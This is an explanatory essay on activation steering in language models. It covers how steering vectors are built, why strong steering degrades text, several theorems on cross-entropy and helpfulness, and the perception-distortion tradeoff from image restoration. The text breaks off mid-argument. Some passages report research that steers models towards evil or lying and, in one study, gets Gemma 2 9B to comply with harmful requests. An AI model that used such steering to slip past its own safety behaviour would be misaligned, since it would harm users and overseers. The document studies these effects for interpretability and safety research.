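# Steering strength and natural internal states in language models: is the tradeoff unavoidable?

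## What steering does to a model, and what counts as natural

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. Developers use it to make a model more cheerful or more honest, or to find out what the model does when some internal signal is stronger than usual. It requires no retraining, and a hundred pairs of example texts can be enough. Its well-known fault is that weak steering does little and strong steering ruins the text. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether a better method could avoid it.

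### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in steering experiments), and passes the vector through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the token's own vector. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then

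h′ = h + Attention(norm(h))

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(norm(h′))

where "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The running total that flows up the stack is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or internal state. From the last activation the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it and starts again.

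Because layers only add, whatever an outsider adds halfway up travels on to the end, together with the later layers' reactions to it. Steering exploits this. At some chosen layer, usually near the middle, the operation is

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction associated with a concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength. Most experiments add the same αv to every token's activation. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

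The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with a toy vocabulary of letters in which the concept is "lower case". Take four texts with the concept and four without, and record the model's activation on each. With invented activations of two numbers instead of thousands, the record might look like this:

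| Lower-case text | Activation | Upper-case text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | (3, 1) | ABB | (0, 1) |
| bba | (5, 1) | AAB | (2, 1) |
| acc | (4, 2) | CAC | (1, 0) |
| cca | (4, 4) | CBA | (1, 2) |

The lower-case average is (4, 2) and the upper-case average is (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). Suppose a new upper-case text, BAC, produces the activation (0, 2). At α = 1, steering moves it to (3, 3), among the lower-case states. At α = 5, steering moves it to (15, 7), while no number in the table is larger than 5. The layers above then receive an input unlike any they received in training.

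Real steering vectors are computed the same way. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one attribute and recorded the activation at the last token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took 500 generated texts expressing a trait such as joy or evil, averaged the activations over all tokens, and subtracted the average for 500 texts that the model had written from an empty prompt. Adding the difference of means at α = 1 moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other. This guarantees nothing about any single activation, because every activation shifts by the same vector and the group keeps its original shape.

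### What happens as the strength rises

Braun and colleagues steered thirteen models while they summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, at strengths from −5 to 5. When they steered towards a topic, strengths between −1 and 1 changed little. Above 1 the summaries clearly focused on the topic, and this focus increased up to a strength of about 2. At 5 the quality of the text dropped sharply, and so did the topic scores.

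The damage came in two stages as steering strength increased. At first the sentences stayed sound, but the models invented facts that fitted the steering. Unsteered, Llama 3.2 1B summarised one news article as a story of public criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. Steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it described praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers. At still higher strengths the models repeated words associated with the steering vector. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from a Llama model steered towards scientific testing methods, which wrote "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

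These stages don't occur at fixed values of α. Larger models kept working at strengths that broke smaller ones. The effect of α also depends on the length of v, so a strength of 2 may mean quite different amounts of steering in two papers. Luo and colleagues therefore set α as a multiple of the average length of an activation, and they observed that the added vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer.

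Researchers usually measure the decline by having a second language model judge the output. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), the judge rates fluency from 0, for incomprehensible or repetitive text, to 2, for almost perfect text, and separately rates how strongly the concept appears. As strength rose, the concept score went up while fluency and relevance to the instruction went down. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports a steep decline for difference-of-means steering on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, but the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following, which is low when either score is low, dropped from 1.01 to 0.25. At strength 4, the harmonic mean was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising.

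A concept score can rise even when the text is gibberish, because gibberish may contain many words related to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge that was instructed to count any concept-related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference, the model's leaning towards the concept, from utility, the model's ability to produce a coherent answer to the task. Its example of high preference with no utility is a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". The tradeoff curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best fluency a method reaches at each concept score as α varies, and for ordinary steering it slopes downwards.

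### Three meanings of "natural"

The standard explanation for the slope is that steered activations stop resembling the ones the model forms on its own. This could mean at least three things, and people on different sides of the debate tend to mean different ones.

A state is *reachable* if some prompt would produce exactly that state in the unsteered model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses this standard. It is strict because prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so there are gaps between the states that prompts can produce.

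A state is *typical* if it lies where natural states are common. Typicality is a matter of degree, unlike reachability. To make typicality precise, Xu and colleagues assume that activation space contains a low-dimensional set, the activation manifold, such that for inputs the model handles well, the activation falls within a small distance ε of the set with probability at least 1 − δ. A state far from this set is off-manifold. Luo and colleagues instead learned the region from data by training a diffusion model (the type of generative model behind many image generators) on a billion activations.

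The third meaning concerns a whole population. Steered states or outputs are *matched* if together they have the same distribution as natural ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes steering this way, as a map from the distribution of activations on texts without a concept to the distribution on texts with it. Matching requires choosing which natural population to compare against. Output that is always cheerful will never match the model's output in general, but it could match what the model writes when a prompt calls for cheerfulness.

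A simple case shows how the three differ. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages lay in order around a loop. As an idealisation, we can treat natural states as lying on such a ring, split equally among the seven days.

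- A prompt of random symbols produces a state far from the ring. The state is reachable and not typical.
- Steering puts a state on the ring, a hair's breadth from the nearest point that any prompt produces. It is typical and not reachable.
- Steering replaces every state with one ordinary Wednesday state. Each state is now both reachable and typical, but the population is not matched, and the model answers "Wednesday" to every question.
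- Steering moves every state exactly three days round the ring. The population is just what it was before, each state passes every test, and all the answers are wrong.

The last case shows that a state can be natural in all three senses and still be wrong for the prompt.

A model can also write fluent text from an unnatural state, or garbled text from a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that some departures from natural states have no effect. If W is the matrix that the next step of the computation applies, and u is a vector with Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh, however far h + u is from a natural state. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear-cut example from practice. When Llama 3.3 70B was steered off the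 subject of its task, it broke off at a rate of 3.8 per cent with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Conversely, an unsteered model that reads a page of garble is in a reachable state by definition, and may well continue with more garble.

### Measuring the departure

Three quantities recur in the arguments. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a model's predictions on a body of text. For a text of T tokens y₁ … y_T it is

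H = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | earlier tokens)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one quarter scores log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The exponential of this number is the perplexity, here 4.

Researchers use cross-entropy in two different ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran steered models over a million tokens of ordinary web text, which measures how much steering harms prediction in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead has the steered model write text and measures how unlikely the first 50 tokens are under the unsteered model. A low score on this second measure does not prove that the text is good. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in strength cut the perplexity of text from a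 small Gemma model from 60.5 to 19.6, because the output had turned into repeated words, which are easy to predict.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, and it depends on their order. For a fair coin P and a coin Q that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. The cross-entropy of predictions Q on text drawn from P equals KL(P‖Q) plus the randomness of the text, which no model can remove.

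Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats the two distributions as heaps of earth and measures the least work that turns one into the other:

W₁(P, Q) = min E‖X − Y‖

The minimum is over all ways of pairing draws X from P with draws Y from Q, and ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between the paired points. If steering adds αv to every state, the population moves by exactly |α| times the length of v. In the letter example, v has length 3.16, so a strength of 5 moves the population 15.8 units. Grant and colleagues applied this measure to three common kinds of intervention, including one based on mean differences, and found that the altered states were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other.

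Whether altered states count as close to natural ones can depend on whether we use Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. Suppose every natural state is shifted by a tiny amount, so that none of the shifted states is exactly reachable. The Wasserstein distance between the shifted and natural states is also tiny, but the KL divergence is infinite because one distribution puts probability where the other puts none.

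The Fréchet distance, which Luo and colleagues use to compare populations of activations, can miss differences in how later layers process them, because it takes account only of the populations' averages and of how their coordinates vary together. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, built synthetic activations that match natural ones in both respects, then measured how much each vector grew in length as it passed through the model's layers. At the most revealing layers, growth alone separated synthetic from natural activations almost perfectly, with scores between 0.965 and 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

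### The question and three answers

Could some method of steering deliver more of the wanted behaviour without any loss, or does mathematics rule that out?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". They proved in a simplified model that steering in either direction along a difference of means raises cross-entropy, even at small strengths, and they found the same pattern in real models.

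Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the problem to crude interventions. The model's activations for the weekdays form a ring. A straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the empty middle, while the path around the ring passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved activations along the curve, the model's answers shifted smoothly from one day to the next and stayed close to answers it gives without steering. Luo and colleagues agree about the cause, but they steer in a straight line and then pull the result back towards the manifold.

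Finlayson and colleagues argue that later layers draw disturbed activations into "basins", regions that natural activations occupy, so the model can tolerate a good deal of disturbance. On their account, the effect of steering depends mostly on whether it moves the activation across the boundary into the basin for the wanted behaviour.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they are not all about the same kind of loss. A model steered into Greek will get worse at predicting English web pages, however good its Greek is, so steering could be certain to raise cross-entropy on ordinary text without being certain to reduce fluency. The weekday experiments measure probabilities over a handful of possible answers, so a smooth shift from Monday to Thursday doesn't show that a steered model can write a page of readable prose.

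## The view that stronger steering must cost something

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved their result on cross-entropy in a toy language model simple enough to give an exact formula for what steering does. A concept in this model is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Lower-case letters might form one concept, capitals another and Greek letters a third. Each context, the text the model has read so far, contains tokens of only one concept. Each token has one probability of coming next after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. For example, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

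The toy model has no layers. It stores one activation h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token a score, or logit. The probabilities are the exponentials of these scores, scaled to sum to one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues let training place each h anywhere, reasoning that a large network is flexible enough to fit almost any data. They also assume training is perfect, so the model's probability for each next token equals that token's frequency in the training data. They concede that real contexts mix concepts, and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

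The steering vector is the usual difference of means. Its effect on a token z depends on a single number, the log-odds M(z):

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over contexts with the concept) − (average of log p(z) over contexts without it)

A token with M = 2 is typically e², or about 7.4, times as likely after contexts with the concept as after contexts without it. In the toy model M is positive for every token of the target concept, and zero or negative for all others. Steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results to sum to one:

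p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

### Why most tokens become likelier and then rarer

As α rises, the probability of a token changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × [M(z) − M̄(α)]

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds of the next token under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own log-odds exceed this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average climbs as well, and eventually it overtakes every token except those with the very highest M.

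Suppose a model steered towards joy chooses between three words: "ecstatic" (probability 0.01, M = 3), "nice" (0.10, M = 1) and "the" (0.89, M = 0). At α = 1, the probability of "nice" doubles to 0.20. At α = 2 it drops to 0.13, and at α = 3 to 0.02, because the probability of "ecstatic" has risen to 0.97.

As steering strength increases, the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those of tokens inside it. The total probability of the target tokens always rises, following an S-shaped curve. If a concept contains none of the tokens with extreme log-odds, its probability falls toward zero under strong steering in either direction. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe such concepts as returning to their unsteered level, but their own formula gives zero.) Over some range of strengths, therefore, the target concept is common and many words are still likely. Beyond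 that range, only the few words with the highest log-odds remain likely, which fits the looping text that strong steering produces in practice.

### The price in cross-entropy

For small α, the increase in cross-entropy on the training data is approximately

ΔH ≈ ½ Σ_j π_j Var_j(M(Z)) α²

Here π_j is the share of the data that has context j, and Var_j(M(Z)) is the variance of the log-odds over the tokens Z that can follow it. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only when all the possible next tokens have the same M, in which case steering changes nothing. So steering that has any effect raises cross-entropy, in either direction.

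Suppose a target token has probability 0.1 and M = 2 in some context, and every other token has M = 0. At α = 0.5, the target's weight becomes 0.1 × e¹ = 0.272. The other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.9, so after rescaling the target has probability 0.272/1.172, or about 0.23. The exact increase in cross-entropy is the logarithm of the total weight minus α times the average log-odds, or log 1.172 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.059 nats. The variance is 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the quadratic formula gives 0.045 nats.

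| Strength α | Probability of target token | Increase in cross-entropy (nats) | Quadratic formula | Nats per 0.1 of probability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The last column shows why weak steering does little harm relative to its gain. When α is near zero, the gain in probability is proportional to α and the harm to α². Halving the strength therefore halves the gain but quarters the harm, so the harm per unit of gain approaches zero as α does.

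### Worse text or different text?

A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, so any change to its predictions raises the cross-entropy. A steering vector does this, and so does an instruction to be cheerful, if the model follows it. The increase equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, whether or not the user wanted the change.

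The toy model itself contains a case of steering that does no harm at all. Compute the steering vector from lower-case and capital-letter contexts, and apply it to a capital-letter context at α = 1. The probability of each token becomes

p(z | capitals) × p(z | lower case) / p(z | capitals) = p(z | lower case)

The steered model makes exactly the predictions that the unsteered model makes after a lower-case context. Its output is completely natural, but its cross-entropy on the original data has increased.

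The worked example can also be read this way. Suppose the target token is "wonderful", which fills a particular slot in 10 per cent of all restaurant reviews and 45 per cent of reviews by delighted customers, while the other words keep their relative shares. At α = 1, cross-entropy rises by 0.29 nats on reviews in general and falls by 0.41 nats on those by delighted customers. The theorem therefore proves that steered text is different, but not that it is worse.

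A more worrying kind of damage appears in the toy model when the steering overshoots. At α = 2, the capital-letter context gets probabilities proportional to p(z | lower case)² / p(z | capitals), which in general match no context in the data. If a context is already in lower case, any positive α overshoots.

Even the claim that the weakest steering does some harm assumes perfect training. Without that assumption, cross-entropy can have a nonzero slope at α = 0, equal to the average log-odds under the model's predictions minus the average in the data. If the true frequency of the token in the worked example were 0.15 instead of 0.1, steering at α = 0.23 would correct the model's error and lower cross-entropy by 0.012 nats. Real models do seem to leave room for such improvement on particular tasks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of steering methods on eleven kinds of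 side effect in two Gemma models, reports that weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to change. At higher strengths, side effects generally grew with the wanted behaviour.

### Steering until the prompt no longer matters

Taimeskhanov and colleagues have another theorem, about very large strengths, and it describes a loss that nobody could mistake for a change of style. It also applies to real transformers. If we add αv at some layer, the final activation is

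h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation before steering and R(α) is the sum of the updates that all the later layers add. Each of those layers rescales its input to a standard size before computing anything, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit. At a high enough strength it swamps the other two, and after the last rescaling only the direction of v is left. The logits approach norm(v)Wᵀ, where W now stands for the real model's output matrix, and this expression does not contain the prompt.

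A model in this condition gives the same next-token probabilities whether the user has asked for a recipe or a proof. Its cross-entropy stops rising, since there is nothing further to lose. (In the toy model, which has no rescaling step, cross-entropy would go on rising forever.)

The result holds for any fixed vector, so it is the best evidence that steering must eventually do harm. But it concerns strengths that grow without limit and does not establish the strength at which the text begins to deteriorate. Harm at α = 200 is irrelevant if α = 2 already produces all the wanted behaviour. The proof also assumes that the activation moves ever further along a straight line, so it does not cover methods that follow a curved path among natural states.

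### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network of 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using 12 concepts that included joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

For single tokens, they traced the probabilities of the eight most likely at α = 200 back to zero strength. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. When they steered middle or late layers, the most likely tokens usually suited the concept: "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The match was poorer when they steered early layers. The log-odds were less reliable than in the toy model for predicting which tokens would dominate. Log-odds computed at the final layer identified these tokens, but those computed at intermediate layers, where steering normally takes place, generally did not.

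To measure concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoid, with exceptions for early layers, for Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying. In some cases the most likely token was a full stop or a dash, and the concept score dropped. Other irregularities came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge initially counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced an early peak followed by a dip. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of this effect.

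The cross-entropy results were the most regular. On ordinary web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and flattened out at large strengths. Imperfect training must therefore have left little room for steering to lower cross-entropy for these concepts.

Unlike these curves, a test with fixed right answers can at least partly separate bad text from unusual text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a model towards evil and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The model's score fell as the steering strength increased. Evil is an awkward choice for this test because a model playing an evil character might give wrong answers deliberately.

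### Safer answers against correct answers

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) make exam performance central to their theory in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They measure alignment by a score B, which is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one and ranges from −1 to 1. They measure helpfulness by the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the steering.

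Their theorem on alignment rests on two assumptions. Steering at strength α moves the final activation by a distance λα, and this movement raises the logit of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least Δ per unit of distance. The odds of an aligned answer then grow by a factor of at least e^(Δλα), which gives

B(α) ≥ tanh(½Δλα + artanh B₀)

where B₀ is the score without steering. (The published theorem omits the ½, but the proof produces it.) The function tanh is another S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends, so for a model that starts somewhere in the middle the guaranteed gain is roughly linear. A model with B₀ = −0.5 has odds of 1 to 3 and reaches even odds when Δλα = 1.1. A model with B₀ = −0.98 starts from odds of 1 to 99 and needs 4.6. Such a model shows little improvement at first, although its other abilities may already be suffering,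 so the cheap range can end before the behaviour has changed much.

For helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering pushes the logits of the likely answers at random, with no preference for the correct one. Because logits pass through an exponential, raising one wrong answer's logit adds more weight than lowering an equally likely one's by the same amount removes. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each. Steering raises one wrong answer's logit by x relative to the correct answer and lowers the other's by x. Their combined weight, relative to a fixed 0.8 for the correct answer, changes from 0.2 to 0.1 × (eˣ + e⁻ˣ). When x is small, this is about 0.2 + 0.1x², because the effects proportional to x cancel, so the loss is quadratic. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.80 to 0.78 at x = 0.5, to 0.72 at x = 1 and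 to 0.52 at x = 2.

The general bound is

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) κ (1 + ½c²α²)]

Here P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, c measures how fast the random pushes grow with strength, and κ is a constant of at most one half. The bound can fail when the correct answer receives the largest or smallest push, which happens half the time with four options. As steering becomes very strong, the option with the largest push takes all the probability. Which option that is on each question is arbitrary, so the model scores no better than chance on average over many questions.

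Wolf and colleagues tested both halves of the theory on Llama 2 13B. They steered the original model towards harmlessness and away from racism, and the safety-trained chat version in the opposite directions. They extracted the steering vectors from 128 pairs of texts. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive in every case. They then applied the same vectors while the models answered MMLU questions in international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near zero strength. As strength increased, it fell slowly at first, then faster, and approached the chance level of 25 per cent. They described the loss at 2.5 as "still not too great". Scores on a set of programming problems followed the same pattern.

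These experiments are better evidence of damage than web-text cross-entropy, because making a model less racist should not change its answers on genetics. They are weaker evidence for the theorems. Fitting tanh curves to the alignment scores gave a slope constant between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements of the model's internal states gave 0.1 to 0.4. For the loss of helpfulness, the fitted values of c were 0.33 to 0.66 and the measured values were 0.1 to 0.4. For harmful instructions, the model always produced its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction flipped abruptly. The curve was smooth because it averaged 100 instructions that flipped at different strengths.

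Wolf and colleagues observed losses at low steering strengths, but their theorem on helpfulness does not make those losses inevitable. Because κ is at most one half, the bound at α = 0 lies above the model's actual performance, and it drops below that level only once cα exceeds √2. With the fitted values of c, this requires a strength of at least 2.1 to 4.3. The behaviours had already flipped by a strength of 2.5.

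### Are the side effects random?

The argument about helpfulness depends on the assumption that the pushes are random. Wolf and colleagues checked this by looking at the ten most likely tokens for each exam question. The changes in logits, relative to the correct answer, formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose width grew in proportion to the steering strength. This supports the assumption for exam questions, but the pushes are random only in the sense that they scatter across questions. They are fixed for a given model, vector and prompt, so someone who could predict them might be able to avoid them.

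Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that steering one behaviour often changes others. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, and applied those that worked to three models at strengths that left the text intact. A judge model then scored every text on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Vectors with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

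Steering tended to make the models either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to predict whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were correct in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged. Some effects were asymmetric. Steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

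This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a steering vector simply adds noise to everything else the model can do. It doesn't refute Wolf and colleagues, who were concerned with facts about law and genetics, not style. A vector could change a model's style in an orderly way and still add noise to the logits of exam answers.

A more direct test is to choose the shift so that it disturbs less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change along all the directions that steering was not supposed to affect. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, it equals

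(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ, estimated from activations on general text, records how much damage a shift in each direction does. The damage is still quadratic in the size of the shift, as it is for Wolf and colleagues, but the constant now depends on the direction. Suppose a one-unit shift does 9 units of damage along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the amount of the wanted behaviour is 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. A shift of (0.6, 0.8), straight along the steering vector, does 3.88 units of damage. A shift of about (0.10, 1.18) produces the same amount of the behaviour with about 1.47 units of damage.

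Nguyen and colleagues' method makes this kind of choice while keeping the length of the activation fixed. When ordinary steering got Gemma 2 9B to comply with 30 to 40 per cent of harmful requests, the model lost 10 to 20 per cent of its benchmark performance. At equal compliance rates, the model was up to 20 per cent more accurate with the new method than with ordinary steering. On Qwen2.5 14B, higher estimated damage went with lower accuracy across six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

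So a substantial part of the loss comes from imprecise vectors. A better direction lowers the constant in front of α², but the constant reaches zero only if some direction produces the behaviour without disturbing anything else important. How small it can get for a given change in behaviour is a separate question. Wolf and colleagues attribute the noise to taking one large step in one direction, and suggest that fine-tuning, which takes many small steps and accounts for several behaviours, doesn't have to produce it.

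### Decay as an assumption

Xu and colleagues attribute the model's loss of ability to activations leaving the activation manifold. They represent this with a validity function, which is 1 when the later layers handle an activation reliably and declines towards 0 with distance from the manifold. They assume that average validity falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, and that this fall accounts for most of the loss.

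The assumption is plausible, since a straight line will sooner or later leave a curved surface. But the decline is the very thing that an argument for necessity would have to prove, and here it is a premise. Nor do Xu and colleagues derive its shape. They chose

D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)²/L]^(−p)

as a convenient smooth curve. Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold again, L sets how quickly validity falls on either side of that point, and p sets how steeply. Utility, on a log-odds scale, is then a constant times D(α) plus another constant. Preference for the concept is a straight line in α multiplied by D(α), plus a constant, so it rises steadily at first and bends once validity begins to fail. The formula even allows validity to rise between zero and α₀, which the original assumption rules out.

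The curves accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in most settings on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Similar curves also fit the results when Xu and colleagues scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down. But each side of zero has its own α₀, L and p, and with six adjustable numbers plus the constants, such a curve will fit most smooth humps. Xu and colleagues also fitted the curves to steering strength rather than to measured distance from a manifold, so a close fit cannot confirm that distance is the cause.

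Their measure of utility has a weakness similar to that of cross-entropy. For each prompt they prepare two answers, one with the concept and one without, and define utility as the total probability the model gives to the pair. If steering moves probability to any other answer, measured utility falls, even if that answer is a perfectly good restaurant review.

Results with a training objective called SPLIT are evidence against a fixed tradeoff between steering strength and text quality. SPLIT trains steering vectors by rewarding a preference for the concept and penalising high cross-entropy on both prepared answers. On AxBench, a standard set of steering tasks scored from 0 to 2, difference-of-means steering of Gemma 2 9B had an average concept score of 1.16, and the harmonic mean of its concept, fluency and instruction-following scores was 1.06. The SPLIT vector scored 1.85 and 1.65, although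 both methods add a fixed vector to the activation. The harmonic mean includes the concept score, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was in fluency, but ruined text would have lowered it.

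## The perception-distortion theorem and how far it applies to steering

The theorems of Taimeskhanov and colleagues cover one method, adding a difference of means, and the results with SPLIT suggest that other methods can do better. Proving the loss unavoidable would require a theorem that covers every possible method. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves such a theorem for image restoration. Once a program for repairing damaged photographs is good enough, it can become more accurate only by making its pictures look less real. Steering seems to pose a similar choice between doing what the user asked and staying natural, so this section examines the theorem's assumptions and whether steering meets them.

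### Accuracy and realism

Let X be an original photograph, Y a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy, and X̂ a restoration program's estimate of X. The program receives only Y but may use random numbers, so in general it assigns to each Y a probability distribution over possible outputs X̂.

Blau and Michaeli judge a method by two numbers. Distortion is the average error

E[Δ(X, X̂)]

where Δ is any measure of difference that is zero for identical pictures, such as the squared difference in brightness summed over all pixels. Perceptual quality is a divergence

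d(p_X, p_X̂)

between the distribution of original pictures and the distribution of restored ones, and lower is better. This is the "matched" standard of naturalness applied to pictures. One choice for d is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose an ideal observer sees one picture, which is equally likely to be real or restored. The observer tells which it is with probability ½ + ½d, so at d = 0 the observer might as well toss a coin.

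A program that ignored Y and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality and terrible distortion. What matters is how real the pictures can look at a given level of accuracy:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

The minimum is over all possible methods, not just known ones. The theorem is that P(D) never rises as D rises, for any error measure Δ. If d is convex in its second argument, as total variation and KL divergence are, then P(D) is also convex. The curve is then steepest at low distortion, where a small gain in accuracy reduces realism the most.

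Raising the distortion limit D allows more methods and excludes none, so the lowest achievable divergence d cannot rise. Convexity follows from tossing a fair coin for each photograph to choose between the best method at distortion D₁ and the best at D₂. The average error is then at most the average of D₁ and D₂. The output distribution is an equal mixture of the two methods' output distributions, and because d is convex, its divergence from p_X is at most the average of their divergences. The best method at that distortion must do at least as well as this mixture. A biased coin extends the argument to unequal weightings of D₁ and D₂.

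### Why lost information forces a choice

A curve that is zero everywhere is also non-increasing and convex, so this theorem alone does not establish a conflict. The conflict arises because Y has lost information about X. When several originals could have produced the same damaged copy, the most accurate estimate is usually a compromise between them, which may not look like any of them.

Blau and Michaeli illustrate this with an X that can be only −1, 0 or 1, and a Y equal to X plus random noise with variance 1. Let the three values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If Y = 0.5, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0.34, a value that X never takes. Choosing the most probable value instead avoids such averages, but with these probabilities that value is always −1 or 1, so 0 never appears in the output even though it makes up a fifth of the originals.

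The same thing happened with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. Averaging produced blurred digits. Choosing the most probable original produced a blank image more and more often as the noise increased, because the collection contained many copies of one blank image, making it more probable than any particular digit.

For squared error the conflict is strict. The most accurate estimate, X*, is the average of X given Y. The variance of the originals equals the variance of X* plus the average squared error of X*. So if X* makes any error, its outputs are less varied than the originals and cannot match them. If Y determines X exactly, the error is zero and the outputs match. For other measures of error, Blau and Michaeli proved a weaker result, that if Y leaves X uncertain and there is a unique most accurate method, its outputs either fail to match the originals or would fail to match them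 after an arbitrarily small change in the problem.

These results force a tradeoff only on methods already near the boundary. When Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs for enlarging photographs, none combined very low error with very high realism, and the programs that came closest to doing so traded one for the other. Programs further away could still improve in both respects. Likewise, steering may have a limit even though SPLIT outperforms difference-of-means steering, and a falling tradeoff curve for one steering method is not enough to establish one.

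### The exact price for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve for one important case. They use squared error for distortion, and they measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂, which is the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired draws from two distributions. They turn the question round and ask for the lowest distortion D at a given perceptual distance P:

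D(P) = D* + [(P* − P)₊]²

Here D* is the error of X*, P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the outputs of X* and the originals, and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula depends on the photographs and the damage only through D* and P*.

It follows from three facts:

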